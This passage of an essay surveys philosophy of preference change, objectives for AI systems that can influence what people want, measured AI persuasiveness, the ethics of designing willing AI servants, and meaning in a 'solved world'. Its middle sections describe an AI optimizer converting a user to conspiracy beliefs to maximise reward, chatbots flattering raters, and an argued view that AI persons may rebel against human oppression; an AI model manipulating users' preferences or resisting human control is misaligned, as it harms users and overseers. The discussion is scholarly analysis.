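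As LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* explains, Elster had a narrow process in mind. The fox stops wanting the grapes without deciding to or noticing, through an unconscious process that relieves the discomfort of wanting something out of reach. The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum worry more about people who have learned to deny themselves. A woman who has been poor all her life may report that she is content, and a planner who relies on her report will conclude that she needs nothing. *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, which discusses young people who turned down higher education, describes Sen and Nussbaum's remedy as considering both what people value and what they have reason to value.

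This remedy can also go wrong, because outsiders can dismiss disabled people's satisfaction as adaptation even though disabled people know better than anyone what their lives are like. A powerful optimizer could use a theory of adaptive preferences to justify overruling anyone whose contentment looks suspicious. Philosophers disagree about whether such preferences are faulty because they lack autonomy or because they involve a loss of well-being, and the autonomy view makes it especially easy to stop listening to deprived people.

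Adapting isn't always a mistake, either. Elster begins his chapter with the fable as told by La Fontaine, who ends by asking whether the fox's response wasn't better than complaining. Elster also quotes the economist Serge-Christophe Kolm, who observed that the fox would be practising good Buddhism if he hadn't deceived himself about the grapes. Someone who thinks "they are probably sweet, but I can be happy without them" has also adapted to not being able to reach the grapes, without believing anything false.

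### What separates education from conditioning

Learning, therapy and education change what people want too, and most people approve of them. Schools set out to teach fairness and self-control, and public health campaigns try to make people stop wanting cigarettes. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that no one has a set of preferences untouched by outside influence. People come to value an option more after choosing it, especially if they had only a weak preference beforehand. Even asking people what they want can change the answer, so an optimizer that was never allowed to affect anyone's preferences could hardly talk to them.

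An acceptable change in what someone wants might differ from an unacceptable one in five obvious ways: who caused it, and whether the person consented to it, can reverse it, approves of it afterwards, and knows how it happened. Aldous Huxley's *Brave New World* (1932) is a good test of all five. In the novel, the state conditions children to love the work and rank it has assigned them. They grow up cheerful and take a drug called soma when they feel unhappy.

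| Case | Cause | Consent before | Reversible | Approval after | Awareness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parfit's drug | Someone else | No | No | No | Yes |
| *Brave New World* | The state | No | Hardly | Yes | Partly |
| A good upbringing | Parents and teachers | No | Hardly | Usually | Partly |
| A pill for contentment | The person herself | Yes | If it wears off | Yes | Yes |
| Learning to like opera | The person herself | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |

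Parfit's drug fails nearly every test, as it should. But the citizens of Huxley's state and a well-brought-up child have almost the same marks, and so do the pill and the opera lover. If a reader approves of one member of each pair and not the other, her reasons must lie outside the table. (Huxley's state also designs embryos for their castes, and creating beings with chosen desires removes the earlier self who might have objected.)

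One such reason is that some preferences stay open to correction. Someone who has learned to like opera can still notice that a performance is dull, and a good education gives a child the means to criticize her teachers. Huxley's citizens, by contrast, learn to stop thinking whenever a doubt arises. A contentment pill seems worse the more it resembles their training. If it calms a woman enough to see that her job is bearable, she can still notice when the job gets worse, but if it makes her content with any job, she can no longer judge her job by how content she is.

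This test can't settle every case, because many ordinary attachments don't change under criticism. A mother doesn't love her son less when she learns of a more talented child, and few people would want her to.

### Choosing for the person one will become

People sometimes choose a change knowing that they will see things differently afterwards. The philosopher L. A. Paul discusses such choices in *Transformative Experience* (2014). In her opening example, you can become a vampire, and all your friends who have done so are delighted. You can't imagine what being a vampire is like, and their delight may only show that vampires like being vampires. Paul thinks that having a first child is similar in both respects, so people can't decide whether to have one simply by imagining the result and asking how much they would like it.

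Richard Pettigrew, another philosopher, proposes a compromise. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) summarizes his view as saying that a rational choice should use a weighted combination of a person's past, present and future values. This explains why a prospective mother should consider both her future self, who will love the child, and her present self, who loves her work. However, she has to choose the weights herself, and the woman in the grey room would be safe if her present values had a weight of 0.6 but not if they had 0.5. The weights would also have to apply to values that somebody else planned to give her, so an optimizer that can create her future self could bias the result by giving that self values that favor the change.

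### Objectives for an AI that can influence people

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) states the problem mathematically. At each time step, the world is in a state s and a person is in a cognitive state θ, which covers her preferences, beliefs and moods. The AI takes an action a, which affects both states at the next step. The reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) gives the value that she would assign, when in cognitive state θ, to the world moving from s to s′ after action a, even if she is in a different cognitive state when that happens. A case is "normatively ambiguous" if no policy (a rule for choosing actions) is best according to every reward function that the person could come to have.

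In the paper's main example, an AI can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. At first, Bob gives a rating of −100 to each step in which he sees them and 10 to each step in which he doesn't. Seeing them once turns him into a believer, who rates seeing them at 100 and not seeing them at −100. Suppose the AI maximizes the sum of Bob's ratings, each based on the values he holds at that step. Over T steps, showing him conspiracy theories every time yields −100 + 100(T − 1), and leaving him alone yields 10T. The AI should therefore leave him alone if there are two steps (20 against 0), but convert him if there are three (100 against 30) or ten (800 against 100).

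Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that such an AI might have.

| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, for the whole period | Permits any influence that she ends up approving |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Locks in her starting views, and can make her miserable |
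| Natural shifts reward | Those she would have had without the AI | Gives up on helping her improve them, and can still permit bad influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, with any influence on her forbidden | May leave the AI almost nothing to do |
| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Makes the AI less capable, and still permits clickbait |
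| Privileged reward | One that the designer considers correct | Somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | Every one she could come to have | Often permits only doing nothing |

An AI that maximizes the initial reward can still have a motive to change people, as a case adapted from Parfit shows. Derek's great ambition is to be a poet, but if he became one he would hate it. By the standard of his starting ambition, the AI should push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he would rate his life at −10 every day.

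ParetoUD is the most protective objective on the list. It allows a policy only if it scores at least as high as leaving the person alone under every reward function she could have, and then excludes any permitted policy that another improves on. The grey room ranks below the woman's current life under her present preferences, so the AI may not alter her. It may not convert Bob either. But an objection from one possible self is enough to block a change, so the objective could rule out an education that a person would reject at fifteen even if every older self would be grateful for it.

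These objectives resemble methods already in use. Recommender systems that maximize clicks over time come close to real-time reward. Developers who train chatbots on people's ratings of finished answers use something like final reward, which may partly explain why chatbots flatter users. Shortening the AI's planning horizon removes some slow forms of manipulation, but a system that plans only one step ahead will recommend clickbait, because users lose trust only later.

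Carroll and colleagues then give an example with a different story but the same ratings as Bob's. Diana is tired and scrolling through bad news on her couch. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. She doesn't want it to, but once she has energy she is glad of the nudges and wants more. Many people who want the AI to leave Bob alone would like it to nudge Diana, but no objective that uses only the ratings can favor both choices.

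A critic could answer that the numbers leave out what matters, such as whether Diana hired the trainer. Carroll and colleagues accept that a fuller description would help, but doubt that designers could ever include everything relevant. They also concede that their model has no direct way to express a preference about being influenced, including whether a person consents to it. But consent may not fully explain why people judge the cases differently. People tend to think exercise is good and conspiracy theories are false, so they may be judging the new preference and paying little attention to how the person got it.

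Later work mostly restates this choice. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) recommends that an AI follow "legitimate" changes in people's moral preferences and ignore "illegitimate" ones, and says that telling them apart requires knowing what caused the change. Kanwal and Tran propose governing how preferences develop so that they remain coherent, grounded in evidence, endorsed on reflection and protected from manipulation. A strong optimizer could give someone coherent preferences that she endorses, so the proposal depends mostly on preventing manipulation, and it still needs a definition of manipulation.

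### How well AI can already persuade people

In *Artificial Influence* (2023), Burtell and Woodside gave reasons to expect AI to become more persuasive than people: it never tires, has no reputation to protect, and can draft many replies and send the most effective one. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested whether AI is more persuasive in four experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations.

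Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, ordinary people moved the ratings by 4.7 points, winners of a persuasion tournament by 7.2, 56 elite debaters (including four world champions) by 8.3, and AI systems by about 13. The debaters reached 9.7 after practising against the AI and seeing what it would have written in their place. Of the participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% across the groups of human persuaders. AI was also more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for Save the Children.

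Most of these results concern opinions about policy, measured just after one conversation, and a person can change her mind about a tax without wanting a different life. The effects are also modest. Even so, no individual human persuader had a higher estimated effect than the AI average, and someone who consults an assistant every day spends far more than 14 minutes with it.

The AI's advantage apparently came from supplying more information faster. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human typing speeds and message lengths, it did no better than the coached debaters. This is partly reassuring, since teachers also change minds by supplying information. But a listener can't check dozens of claims in fifteen minutes, and a persuader can mislead her with true statements by leaving out the facts on the other side.

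### Covert change and welcome change

People's judgments are firmest when someone secretly alters a person against her wishes. If the woman learned that her landlord had drugged her into loving the grey room to save on repairs, hardly anyone would think that her love for it excused him. Parfit says an objective-list theorist might count manipulation and deception as bad for people whatever they want. A desire theorist can object that most people strongly want to avoid both. A hedonist has neither objection if the woman never finds out.

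Direct experiments on altered preferences seem to be lacking, and the closest evidence concerns addiction. *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters* (Knobe, 2024) discusses Sandra, who craves heroin and wishes she didn't. Many people think the craving is not part of her true self. Knobe compares the case with a reversed version and concludes that her second-order desire, the wish not to have the craving, does not explain this judgment. If people instead assign to the true self whichever desire they think is better, they will see one conversion as liberation and another as brainwashing even when both happened in the same way. Their answers about Bob and Diana would fit that pattern.

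The word "happy" could also make survey answers misleading. In *The Good in Happiness*, Phillips, Nyholm and Liao examine whether people use it only for a state of mind or also to mean that someone's life is good. A person who denies that the woman in the grey room is happy may accept that she feels wonderful, so a survey would need separate questions about her feelings and her life.

Verdicts are much less firm when the person welcomes the change. Suppose a man who can't have children asks for help to stop wanting them. Most people would approve if a therapist helped him over two years. If a pill did it in an afternoon, some would call it merciful, others would think he had lost something, and many would think both. In either case he consents and ends up wanting the same things. Therapy would give him time to grieve and to change his mind, but it is hard to say how much of the two years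 he would need for that and how much longer therapy takes simply because it is a slow method.

An AI could also bring about a large change through small ones that people welcome. Over a hundred evenings, it might talk the woman out of wanting the sea view, then the garden, then the second window. Each evening she enjoys the conversation, asks for another, and approves of how her tastes have developed. By the end she loves the grey room. She agreed to every step, but on the first evening she would have refused the result.

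## Creating beings who want to serve

In Douglas Adams's comic novel *The Restaurant at the End of the Universe* (1980), a large animal resembling a cow approaches a table, introduces itself as the dish of the day and recommends parts of its body. Arthur Dent, a visitor from Earth, is appalled and asks for a green salad. His companion Zaphod says that eating this animal is better than eating one that doesn't want to be eaten. Arthur has no answer and decides not to think about it. Zaphod orders four rare steaks, and the animal leaves to shoot itself.

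The woman in the grey room had grounds for complaint because she had preferences of her own before the optimizer altered her. The cow has never wanted anything else, so nobody overrode its wishes, and it has no earlier preferences to weigh against its present ones. Nor could anyone have asked for its consent before it existed. Anyone who thinks the cow's makers did wrong therefore needs a different objection.

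### The case for willing servants

The best-known defence of making such beings is the philosopher Steve Petersen's *The ethics of robot servitude* (2007), which considers robots that are persons, meaning that they matter morally as much as humans do. Petersen accepts that it would be wrong to make an existing person servile, or to force anyone to work. But his robots love doing laundry from the moment they exist, as people love a good meal. He compares them to retrievers, which were bred to love fetching. It seems unkind to stop a retriever from fetching, but not to let it fetch. A far more intelligent retriever might enjoy fetching just as much.

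Petersen (2011), in *Designing People to Serve*, imagines a "Person-o-Matic", a machine that makes a person to any specification at the push of a button. His argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection might one day produce humans born with a passion for sculpture, and it would not be wrong to give birth to one.
2. The machine could make an exact duplicate of such a human, and this would be no worse than giving birth to the original.
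3. It makes no moral difference whether the new person consists of flesh or metal.
4. A passion for laundry is as much a person's own as a passion for sculpture.
5. So it would not be wrong to make a robot with a passion for laundry.

Petersen says that if the robot reasons its way out of its love of laundry, making it continue would be slavery. People would also have duties to a robot that still loved its work. For example, if nudity became fashionable and the laundry ran out, they would owe the robot clothes dirtied just so it could wash them.

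Suppose a strong optimizer maximizes total satisfaction, a clean load of laundry is worth 1 unit to a household, and washing a load is worth 10 to the robot. Washing a dirty load yields 11 units, but rewashing clean clothes still yields 10. The optimizer therefore has reason to replace washing machines with robots that love laundry and keep them busy whether or not anyone needs clean clothes.

### Whether anyone is wronged

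The robot can't complain that its makers should have given it a love of sculpture, because a robot that loved sculpture would have been somebody else. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem. Petersen admits that this reasoning leads to strange conclusions. In the fairy tale, the miller's daughter promises her firstborn to Rumpelstiltskin. Without that promise, she would not have married the king and the child would never have existed. If the child would rather have that life than not exist, the promise apparently wrongs nobody.

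Petersen allows that it may be worse to make a launderer than a sculptor, even if nobody is harmed. But someone who can make both adds a contented life by making the launderer too. He argues that if this were wrong because better lives are possible, people should also prevent the births of animals, whose pleasures are simpler still. He acknowledges that accepting the addition of such lives is the most controversial step on one route to the repugnant conclusion.

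This reasoning could justify more than Petersen wants. Adams's cow also seems content, and it would not have existed without its wish to become dinner. Yet Petersen calls making it "probably impermissible" and thinks it wrong to design people who crave tasks that are dangerous for them. He could point to the cow's early death, but a short happy life may still be better for the cow than none. If making the cow was wrong even though it has no complaint, the robot's lack of complaint can't by itself show that making the robot was permissible.

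*Against Willing Servitude* (Bales 2024) rejects the principle that an act is wrong only if it leaves someone worse off. A husband who secretly changes his wife's restaurant order to something healthier may wrong her even if she ends up no worse off. Bales also cites Gregory Kavka's example of a couple who have a child solely to sell it into slavery. This seems wrong even if the child would rather be a slave than not exist. Bales's explanation is that creating someone whose life will lack a central good, such as autonomy, can wrong that person. The slave child clearly lacks autonomy, but it is less clear that a willing servant does.

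### Whether the servant governs itself

Bales considers the case of a servant that is as intelligent as a human. It is happy, may leave whenever it likes and never has to do anything immoral, but all its desires concern service. It vacuums because someone wants a clean room and cooks because someone wants to eat. Bales thinks a being whose desires all derive from another's hardly governs itself. He compares the servant to the deferential wife in an example by the philosopher Thomas Hill. She buys the clothes her husband prefers and invites the guests he wants, but even she probably has some desires of her own, which the servant lacks.

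Bales also objects that the servant's makers chose its desires because those desires would be useful to them. He thinks this impairs its autonomy whatever the desires are.

Petersen can reply that nobody chooses their first desires. Evolution made people hungry, and parents work hard to influence what their children want. Bales agrees that an outside cause doesn't by itself impair autonomy. But evolution isn't an agent, so it can't disrespect anyone, and parents don't have to direct a child's whole life towards their own wishes. Children also acquire many desires that they can later give up, while Bales's servant has no competing desire that might lead it to question its service.

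Petersen thinks a person must be able to reflect on her desires and reject them. Just as Gandhi could reason himself out of eating, a robot could reason itself out of doing laundry, though Petersen expects this to be about as rare. If only one robot in a million ever quit, a critic would say the designers had made the freedom to leave nearly worthless, and Petersen would say the others stayed because they enjoyed their work. The number who leave can't settle the disagreement, because both sides expect it to be small.

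A related objection comes from Immanuel Kant's principle that nobody should use a person merely as a means. Petersen answers that a customer may use a shopkeeper as a means because the customer also respects the shopkeeper's own ends. The robot likewise pursues its own end when it washes clothes. But unlike the shopkeeper, who had ends before the customer arrived, the robot got its end from the person it serves.

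Pruss (2026) goes further and argues that making an artificial person for any purpose treats it as a mere means, even if the purpose is to let it live its own free life. That would rule out making the sculptor as well as the launderer. It may also rule out too much, since parents sometimes plan a child so that it can have a life of its own. To avoid condemning them, Pruss needs to show a morally important difference between making a person and having a child.

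### Whether the servant respects itself

In *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2020) object that Adams's cow doesn't appreciate its own worth. It has a mind like the diners' and deserves as much consideration as they do, yet it gives up its life for their brief pleasure. Schwitzgebel and Garza blame the cow's makers, rather than the cow, for this failure of self-respect.

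Schwitzgebel and Garza also imagine two robots that have the same moral status as humans. Robo-Jeeves, a butler, would gladly die to prevent a 1% chance of his owner's death. An artificial soldier would throw itself in front of a truck that had a 5% chance of killing a human comrade. If each is trading one life against another, the butler values his owner's life at least 100 times as much as his own, and the soldier values its comrade's at least 20 times as much as its own. Given their equal moral status, both badly underestimate their own worth.

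Petersen defends servitude but not suicide. Schwitzgebel and Garza reply that servants have often died early, and that in an emergency the owner will probably get the life vest and the place in the bomb shelter. The butler's desires also depend on his owner's. If his owner irrationally prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, the butler must have the same preferences.

In *Against Designing “Safe” and “Aligned” AI Persons (Even If They’re Happy)*, Schwitzgebel (2025) argues that self-respect is good in itself and that it would be odd to think everyone deserves respect except oneself. A woman who sees a train full of passengers in a mirror, and then recognizes one of them as herself, has no reason to decide that this passenger alone doesn't matter. He accepts that this won't persuade classical utilitarians, since a world full of delighted servants would contain much pleasure and very little suffering.

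Schwitzgebel doesn't think menial work is incompatible with self-respect. He describes Cam, a sixty-year-old man who has cleaned up the student cafeteria at his university since he graduated in the 1980s. Cam enjoys the work and has never looked for a more prestigious job. Petersen's robots could be more like Cam than like Robo-Jeeves. They might do laundry until they got tired of it, then turn to Shakespeare or Mahler. The self-respect objection is much weaker against a robot like that, provided it would also refuse to die for a clean shirt.

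### The character of the maker

The maker of a servant may be acting badly even if the servant has no complaint. Bartek Chomanski's *What's Wrong with Designing People to Serve?* (2019) argues that it is unethical to program human-level artificial agents to be obedient servants. According to Schwitzgebel, Chomanski objects that doing so shows the vice of manipulativeness.

Petersen had already complained that calling the practice vicious explains nothing unless we can say why it is vicious. Manipulativeness is at least a familiar vice. A manipulator gets what he wants by managing other people's desires, and a servant's maker does this more thoroughly than any human manipulator could. But manipulation usually diverts someone from what she would otherwise have wanted, and without its maker the servant would have had no desires at all.

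Another worry is that people who get used to willing servants will expect the same service from everyone else. Petersen answers that people don't assume everyone likes haggis just because some do. He would introduce the robots cautiously and educate the public about them. His answer may be optimistic, because an employer could profit from believing that everyone likes to serve, and few people have a similar incentive to believe that everyone likes haggis.

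### Changing one feature at a time

Objections to creating willing servants can be about the task, the servant's history, its body or its maker's purpose. Comparing cases that differ in only one of these helps show which ones matter.

Suppose the robot loves curing cancer instead of doing laundry. Its makers still chose its desires, and those desires still serve other people. Anyone who approves of the robot scientist but not the robot launderer can't be objecting simply to designed desires. They may think, like John Stuart Mill, that some pleasures are higher than others. Mill ranked two pleasures by which one most people who had experienced both would prefer. Petersen points out that the ranking would then depend on how many of each kind of person the optimizer had made. By this test, it could make laundry a higher pleasure by creating enough launderers.

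Now suppose that the same beings arise by chance. Bales's two objections come apart:

| The being's basic desire | People made it for their own use | It arose by chance |
|---|---|---|
| To do whatever its owner wants | Its desires derive from another's, and its makers chose them for their own benefit | Its desires derive from another's |
| To do laundry for its own sake | Its makers chose its desires for their own benefit | Neither objection applies |

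A reader who is uneasy about all four cases must have some other objection, perhaps to the dullness of the work. A reader who objects only to the cases in the left-hand column cares about how the being came to exist, and would reject step 2 of Petersen's argument. Two exact duplicates can have equally good lives even if someone did wrong in making one of them.

Schwitzgebel and Garza compare two artificial minds that make the same choice after different histories. Sun Probe is a conscious spacecraft whose first act is to dive into the Sun on a three-day scientific mission, which it enjoys immensely. Second Probe grows up with robot parents, goes to school, considers other ways of life, becomes a solar scientist and eventually makes the same dive for the same reasons. Schwitzgebel and Garza think Second Probe's choice is freer, and propose that any artificial mind able to reflect on its values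 should have time to explore and perhaps change them.

A strong optimizer could satisfy this requirement without giving up much control. If it could predict which young probes would freely choose the Sun, it could build only those. Each would have a real childhood and face no pressure, but all would choose the Sun. Schwitzgebel and Garza would then have to say whether it is enough for each probe to have the opportunity to change its mind, or whether some must actually do so.

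People's reactions may also depend on the servant's body. Petersen expects the most resistance to servants made of flesh, because they resemble the workers bred for menial labour in *Brave New World*. In 2007 he noted that an Aristotelian could treat flesh and robot servants differently, since humans may have a natural way to flourish and robots do not. By 2011 he was defending the creation of both. In *Is it good for them too?* (2016), he extends the defence to robots designed for sex and argues that such a life might be very good for the robot. Someone who accepts the launderer but not the sex robot may be reacting to what people do to unwilling humans.

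Petersen bases his claims about what people find intuitive on his own reactions and his students', which are weak evidence of how common those reactions are. An experiment could separately vary the servant's task, its body and how it came to exist, and check whether participants believe the servant is really happy.

The philosophers are often conflicted. Petersen sometimes can't shake the feeling that there is "something ethically fishy here", though he distrusts such feelings because people have often had them about those unlike themselves. Bales worries that he may be projecting human needs onto beings that don't share them. Schwitzgebel calls it "a beautiful, pleasant atrocity" to create Klara, the devoted artificial companion in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *Klara and the Sun* (2021).

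### When nobody knows whether the servant is a person

Schwitzgebel rejects the argument that making AIs willing servants removes the need to decide whether they are conscious. On that argument, people can use an AI as a tool if it isn't conscious, and a conscious one is doing what it most wants to do. He objects that a conscious AI might be a person who deserves equality but is unable to want it. He thinks artificial persons should be free to reject human values and even to rebel if people oppress them, though he also takes seriously the risk that a powerful AI with its own goals could cause human extinction.

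Despite its title, Joanna Bryson's *Robots Should Be Slaves* proposes avoiding the problem by building and owning robots that are servants but not persons. Schwitzgebel and Garza similarly recommend that designers avoid creating an AI if it is unclear whether it would deserve as much moral consideration as a human. But following this advice requires knowing which systems are not persons. Bales doubts that developers could be confident of this as their systems become more sophisticated, and he expects the military and economic benefits of such systems to make it hard to stop building them.

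## Worlds with no problems left: purpose and altered human nature

Developers could avoid the moral problems of willing servants by building machines that do all the work and feel nothing. People would then own everything the machines made and owe the machines nothing. It is less clear how people would spend their time.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom calls such a future a "solved world". Technology meets every practical need, so human effort serves no practical purpose, and people can also redesign human nature.

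### Two kinds of redundancy

In a milder version, machines take over only paid work. Pensioners and the children of the rich already live without jobs, and many of them live well. But they still do things that need doing. A retired woman might swim to stay fit, study Spanish to talk to her son-in-law, and look after her grandchildren. Bostrom calls the loss of paid work "shallow redundancy" and considers it a fairly superficial problem, which a culture that prepared people for leisure could largely solve.

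Under "deep redundancy", a grandmother also loses her practical reasons for doing things outside work. Tiny robots in her blood keep her fit whether or not she swims, and a machine can write Spanish into her brain overnight. Another can look after her grandchildren more patiently than she can. A program that models her taste chooses curtains she likes better than any she would have picked. How redundant she is depends on what she wants. The machine is better at making the grandchildren happy, but it can't replace her if she wants them to know their grandmother.

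According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review: Deep Utopia*, most earlier utopias were shallow, in that people still faced sickness and scarcity but handled them better. Even keen readers of utopian fiction have therefore had little practice judging a deep one.

### Boredom and dullness

People who can edit their own minds can remove the feeling of boredom, which answers the obvious complaint that a solved world would be boring. Their activities could still be dull, if there is such a thing as dullness that belongs to an activity regardless of how it feels. The philosopher John Rawls imagined a man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in parks and on lawns. He is never bored, yet many people would call his life dull.

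Whether dullness matters depends partly on what gives a life meaning, and philosophers disagree about that. When PhilPapers asked whether the meaning of life is subjective, objective or nonexistent, 33% of 1,725 respondents favoured subjective, 32% objective and 16% nonexistent. If meaning depends on a person's own attitudes, editing those attitudes could give her as much meaning as she likes, but it would not help if meaning depends on what she does.

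Bostrom proposes five sources of value for people in a solved world. Some would hold up better than others if people could edit their own minds.

| Source | Example | Effect of editing one's mind |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasure | Delight in being alive | Supplies any amount, whatever the person is doing |
| Rich experience | Close attention to great music | Deepens the attention but doesn't improve the music |
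| Activity for its own sake | Dancing | Could make her love counting grass just as much |
| Artificial purpose | Climbing a mountain without help | Could remove the wish to climb when it gets hard |
| Ties to people and traditions | Keeping a promise to a friend | Could remove the wish to keep the promise, but not the promise |

An artificial purpose needs some protection if people can edit their own minds. Halfway up the mountain, the climber could delete her ambition, or delete her fear and exhaustion so that the climb took no courage. She could ask a friend to block such changes until she reached the top, but she would know that the climb was difficult only because the friend had blocked them.

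Ties to other people give her a more durable purpose, because the reason to act lies partly outside her. If a friend wants a portrait painted by her, a machine's portrait won't do, however good it is. The friend could alter himself to be equally happy with the machine's version, but a friend who has died can't change what he wanted. Promises to the dead may therefore be among the most durable purposes in a solved world, though they may seem minor to someone who used to cure diseases.

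*Bostrom's Deep Utopia* quotes a reviewer who complains that the book surveys possible answers and never settles on one. The complaint is fair, though surveying the answers may be the honest approach if people have no firm verdict on a world with no problems left.

### Games, fun and many communities

The philosopher Bernard Suits gave a more definite answer in *The Grasshopper* (1978). He defined playing a game as voluntarily trying to overcome unnecessary obstacles. A golfer wants the ball in the hole, but she accepts rules against carrying it there because she wants to play golf. In Suits's utopia, where machines provide everything on request, a man who builds a house by hand is playing a game, and so is a scientist who works out an answer she could have looked up. Suits concluded that games would be the only thing left to do, and that they are therefore the ideal of existence.

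Chess gives Suits some support, since millions of people still play it decades after a computer beat the world champion. But chess players also have jobs and families, so their enthusiasm doesn't show that games could fill a whole life. Suits saw the difficulty, and at the end of his book the Grasshopper has a vision in which people learn that they have only been playing games and decide that their lives are worthless.

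John Danaher, in *Automation and Utopia* (2019), considers two responses. People could merge with machines to remain useful, or they could retreat into games and virtual worlds where they can still develop skill and virtue. He prefers the virtual option. Some of the objections to the experience machine can also be raised against it, although players know they are playing and meet real opponents. A person who wanted to cure malaria may also find that an equally difficult game doesn't give her what she wanted, even if it provides everything else.

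In his "fun theory" essays on LessWrong, Eliezer Yudkowsky would instead limit what the machines do. He thinks a good future should keep offering people new things to learn and harder challenges to meet, and he would rather not surround them with minds that outdo them at everything. But this means withholding help. Few people would object if a machine refused to finish a crossword for them, but most would object if it let a child die so that human doctors could still feel useful. The theory needs a rule for the cases in between, such as that of a scientist who has spent thirty years on a problem the machine could solve in a second.

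In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick proposed a framework that doesn't choose a single way of life. People can found whatever communities they like, and anyone may leave. Game lovers could live in one place and contemplatives in another. This is attractive when verdicts are divided, but the right to leave protects only people who are able to want to leave. Suppose one community edits its members so that nobody ever wants to leave, while each of the others loses 1% of its remaining members a year. After a century, the others have kept about 37% of their original members and the first has kept all of them. Someone who judged communities by how many people stay would rank the first highest.

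### Immortality and boredom

A solved world would presumably also cure ageing. In *The Makropulos Case* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams discusses Elina Makropulos, a character in a play by Karel Čapek, who has been 42 for 300 years thanks to an elixir. Everything bores her, and in the end she refuses another dose and dies. Williams thinks her boredom isn't just bad luck. His argument runs roughly as follows:

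1. A person's reasons to go on living come from "categorical" desires, such as the desire to finish a book, which don't merely assume that she will be alive anyway.
2. If her character stays the same, she will eventually exhaust these desires and become bored.
3. If her character changes enough to supply new ones for ever, the life that results no longer answers to anything she wants now.
4. So she has no good reason to want to live for ever.

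The philosopher John Martin Fischer rejects the second step. Some pleasures satisfy a person only once, such as climbing a mountain to prove that she can. Others, like good meals, music and sex, can be enjoyed again after a break, and someone with a varied life could return to them indefinitely. The third step is also doubtful. A girl of ten has little in common with the woman of sixty she will become, yet she has good reason to want to reach sixty. Williams could answer that the girl expects to grow up into a recognizable kind of human life, but it isn't obvious why she wouldn't also have good reason to want to reach 600.

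Williams thinks that boredom can be a kind of perception, and that someone who never feels it may not be noticing enough. He would therefore not be satisfied if Makropulos had her boredom removed through self-editing, though that option seems to make the argument unnecessary. His disagreement with Fischer is then about whether an endless life contains enough worth noticing.

Even if Williams is right, his argument is a stronger objection to living forever than to living for a very long time. A person who expects to be bored after a thousand years still has reason to want the thousand years. The philosophers in the 2020 survey were almost evenly split over choosing immortality. But some of those who refused might accept an elixir they could stop taking, as Makropulos did, so the split may be partly about being trapped in an endless life.

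### What people say they want

Hornsey, Bain and colleagues (2018), in *How much is enough in a perfect world?*, tested the expectation that people would ask for the maximum if they could have as much of a good thing as they liked. They asked people to choose their ideal levels of happiness, pleasure, freedom, health and self-esteem on scales from 0 to 100, as well as their ideal IQ and lifespan. The first study had 2,392 participants in nine countries and regions. The second covered 27 and kept 5,650 participants after removing those who failed the checks, although the abstract gives the number as 6,239.

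On average, people wanted about 70 to 80% of each good thing. In the first study, more than a third asked for complete health, but fewer than one in ten wanted happiness without any sadness. Even when Hornsey and colleagues offered a hypothetical pill for eternal youth, only 29% wanted to live forever, and the median answer was 120 years.

Ideals were more modest in "holistic" cultures, which Hornsey and colleagues define as those influenced mainly by Buddhism, Confucianism, Hinduism, Jainism or Taoism. The ranges in the table come from the two studies.

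| Ideal | Holistic cultures | Other cultures |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the five 0–100 scales | 72–74 | 78–80 |
| Average IQ | 118–125 | 127–128 |
| Median lifespan with normal ageing | 85 | 90 |
| Median lifespan with eternal youth | 100 | 150 |

Some of this moderation probably reflects what people value. The top of the happiness scale meant never being sad, and someone who would want to grieve at her father's funeral should choose less. It is harder to explain why so many wanted less than complete health, since few people see any value in ill health. They may have been thinking of what they could expect to get, like the people who turn down the experience machine because it might break.

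The IQ question came with a diagram whose highest label, "exceptionally gifted", was at 160, which may have discouraged people from imagining a higher IQ. The lifespan question didn't say whether anyone else would get the pill, so a person may choose 120 years to avoid outliving her great-grandchildren, even if she doesn't think 120 years is enough.

The lifespan answers also differed between the two studies, despite the same wording. With eternal youth, the median rose from 150 to 500 years in Peru and fell from 199.5 to 120 in China. A median can shift this much when many people give answers near 100 and many others answer "forever", so a single national figure may not show how divided people are.

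Researchers could separate values from lack of imagination by asking about one birthday at a time. They could ask someone who chose to live to 120 to imagine being 119, healthy, and among friends of the same age. If she would want another year then, and again at every later birthday, her original answer probably reflected a failure to picture being 119. If she still wanted to stop, her answer would be closer to a settled ideal.

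### Why described utopias repel readers

People also tend to dislike utopias that others describe to them. In *Why Describing Utopia Goes Badly*, Karnofsky writes that hardly anyone describes or debates possible utopias these days. In *Visualizing Utopia*, he gives three reasons why descriptions of utopias sound unappealing. They sound dull because they lack conflict and challenge. They sound homogeneous, even totalitarian, because a writer can't easily describe many different ways of life and so ends up describing one. And anything very unlike the present sounds alien.

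The second reason is a fault in the description, since a guidebook that covered only a single day in one family's life would make any city sound oppressive. Whether a world seems alien depends mostly on the reader, and a medieval farmer would probably have found a modern city alien too. The objection that these worlds would be dull is harder to dismiss. Lives may not need conflict the way stories do, but Williams would say they need something similar.

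Researchers could compare reactions to a utopia with reactions to an ordinary good life described in the same style, with no quarrels or setbacks. If readers found both equally dull, they would be reacting to the style. If they found only the utopia dull, the complaint would deserve more attention.

### How small a target the best futures may be

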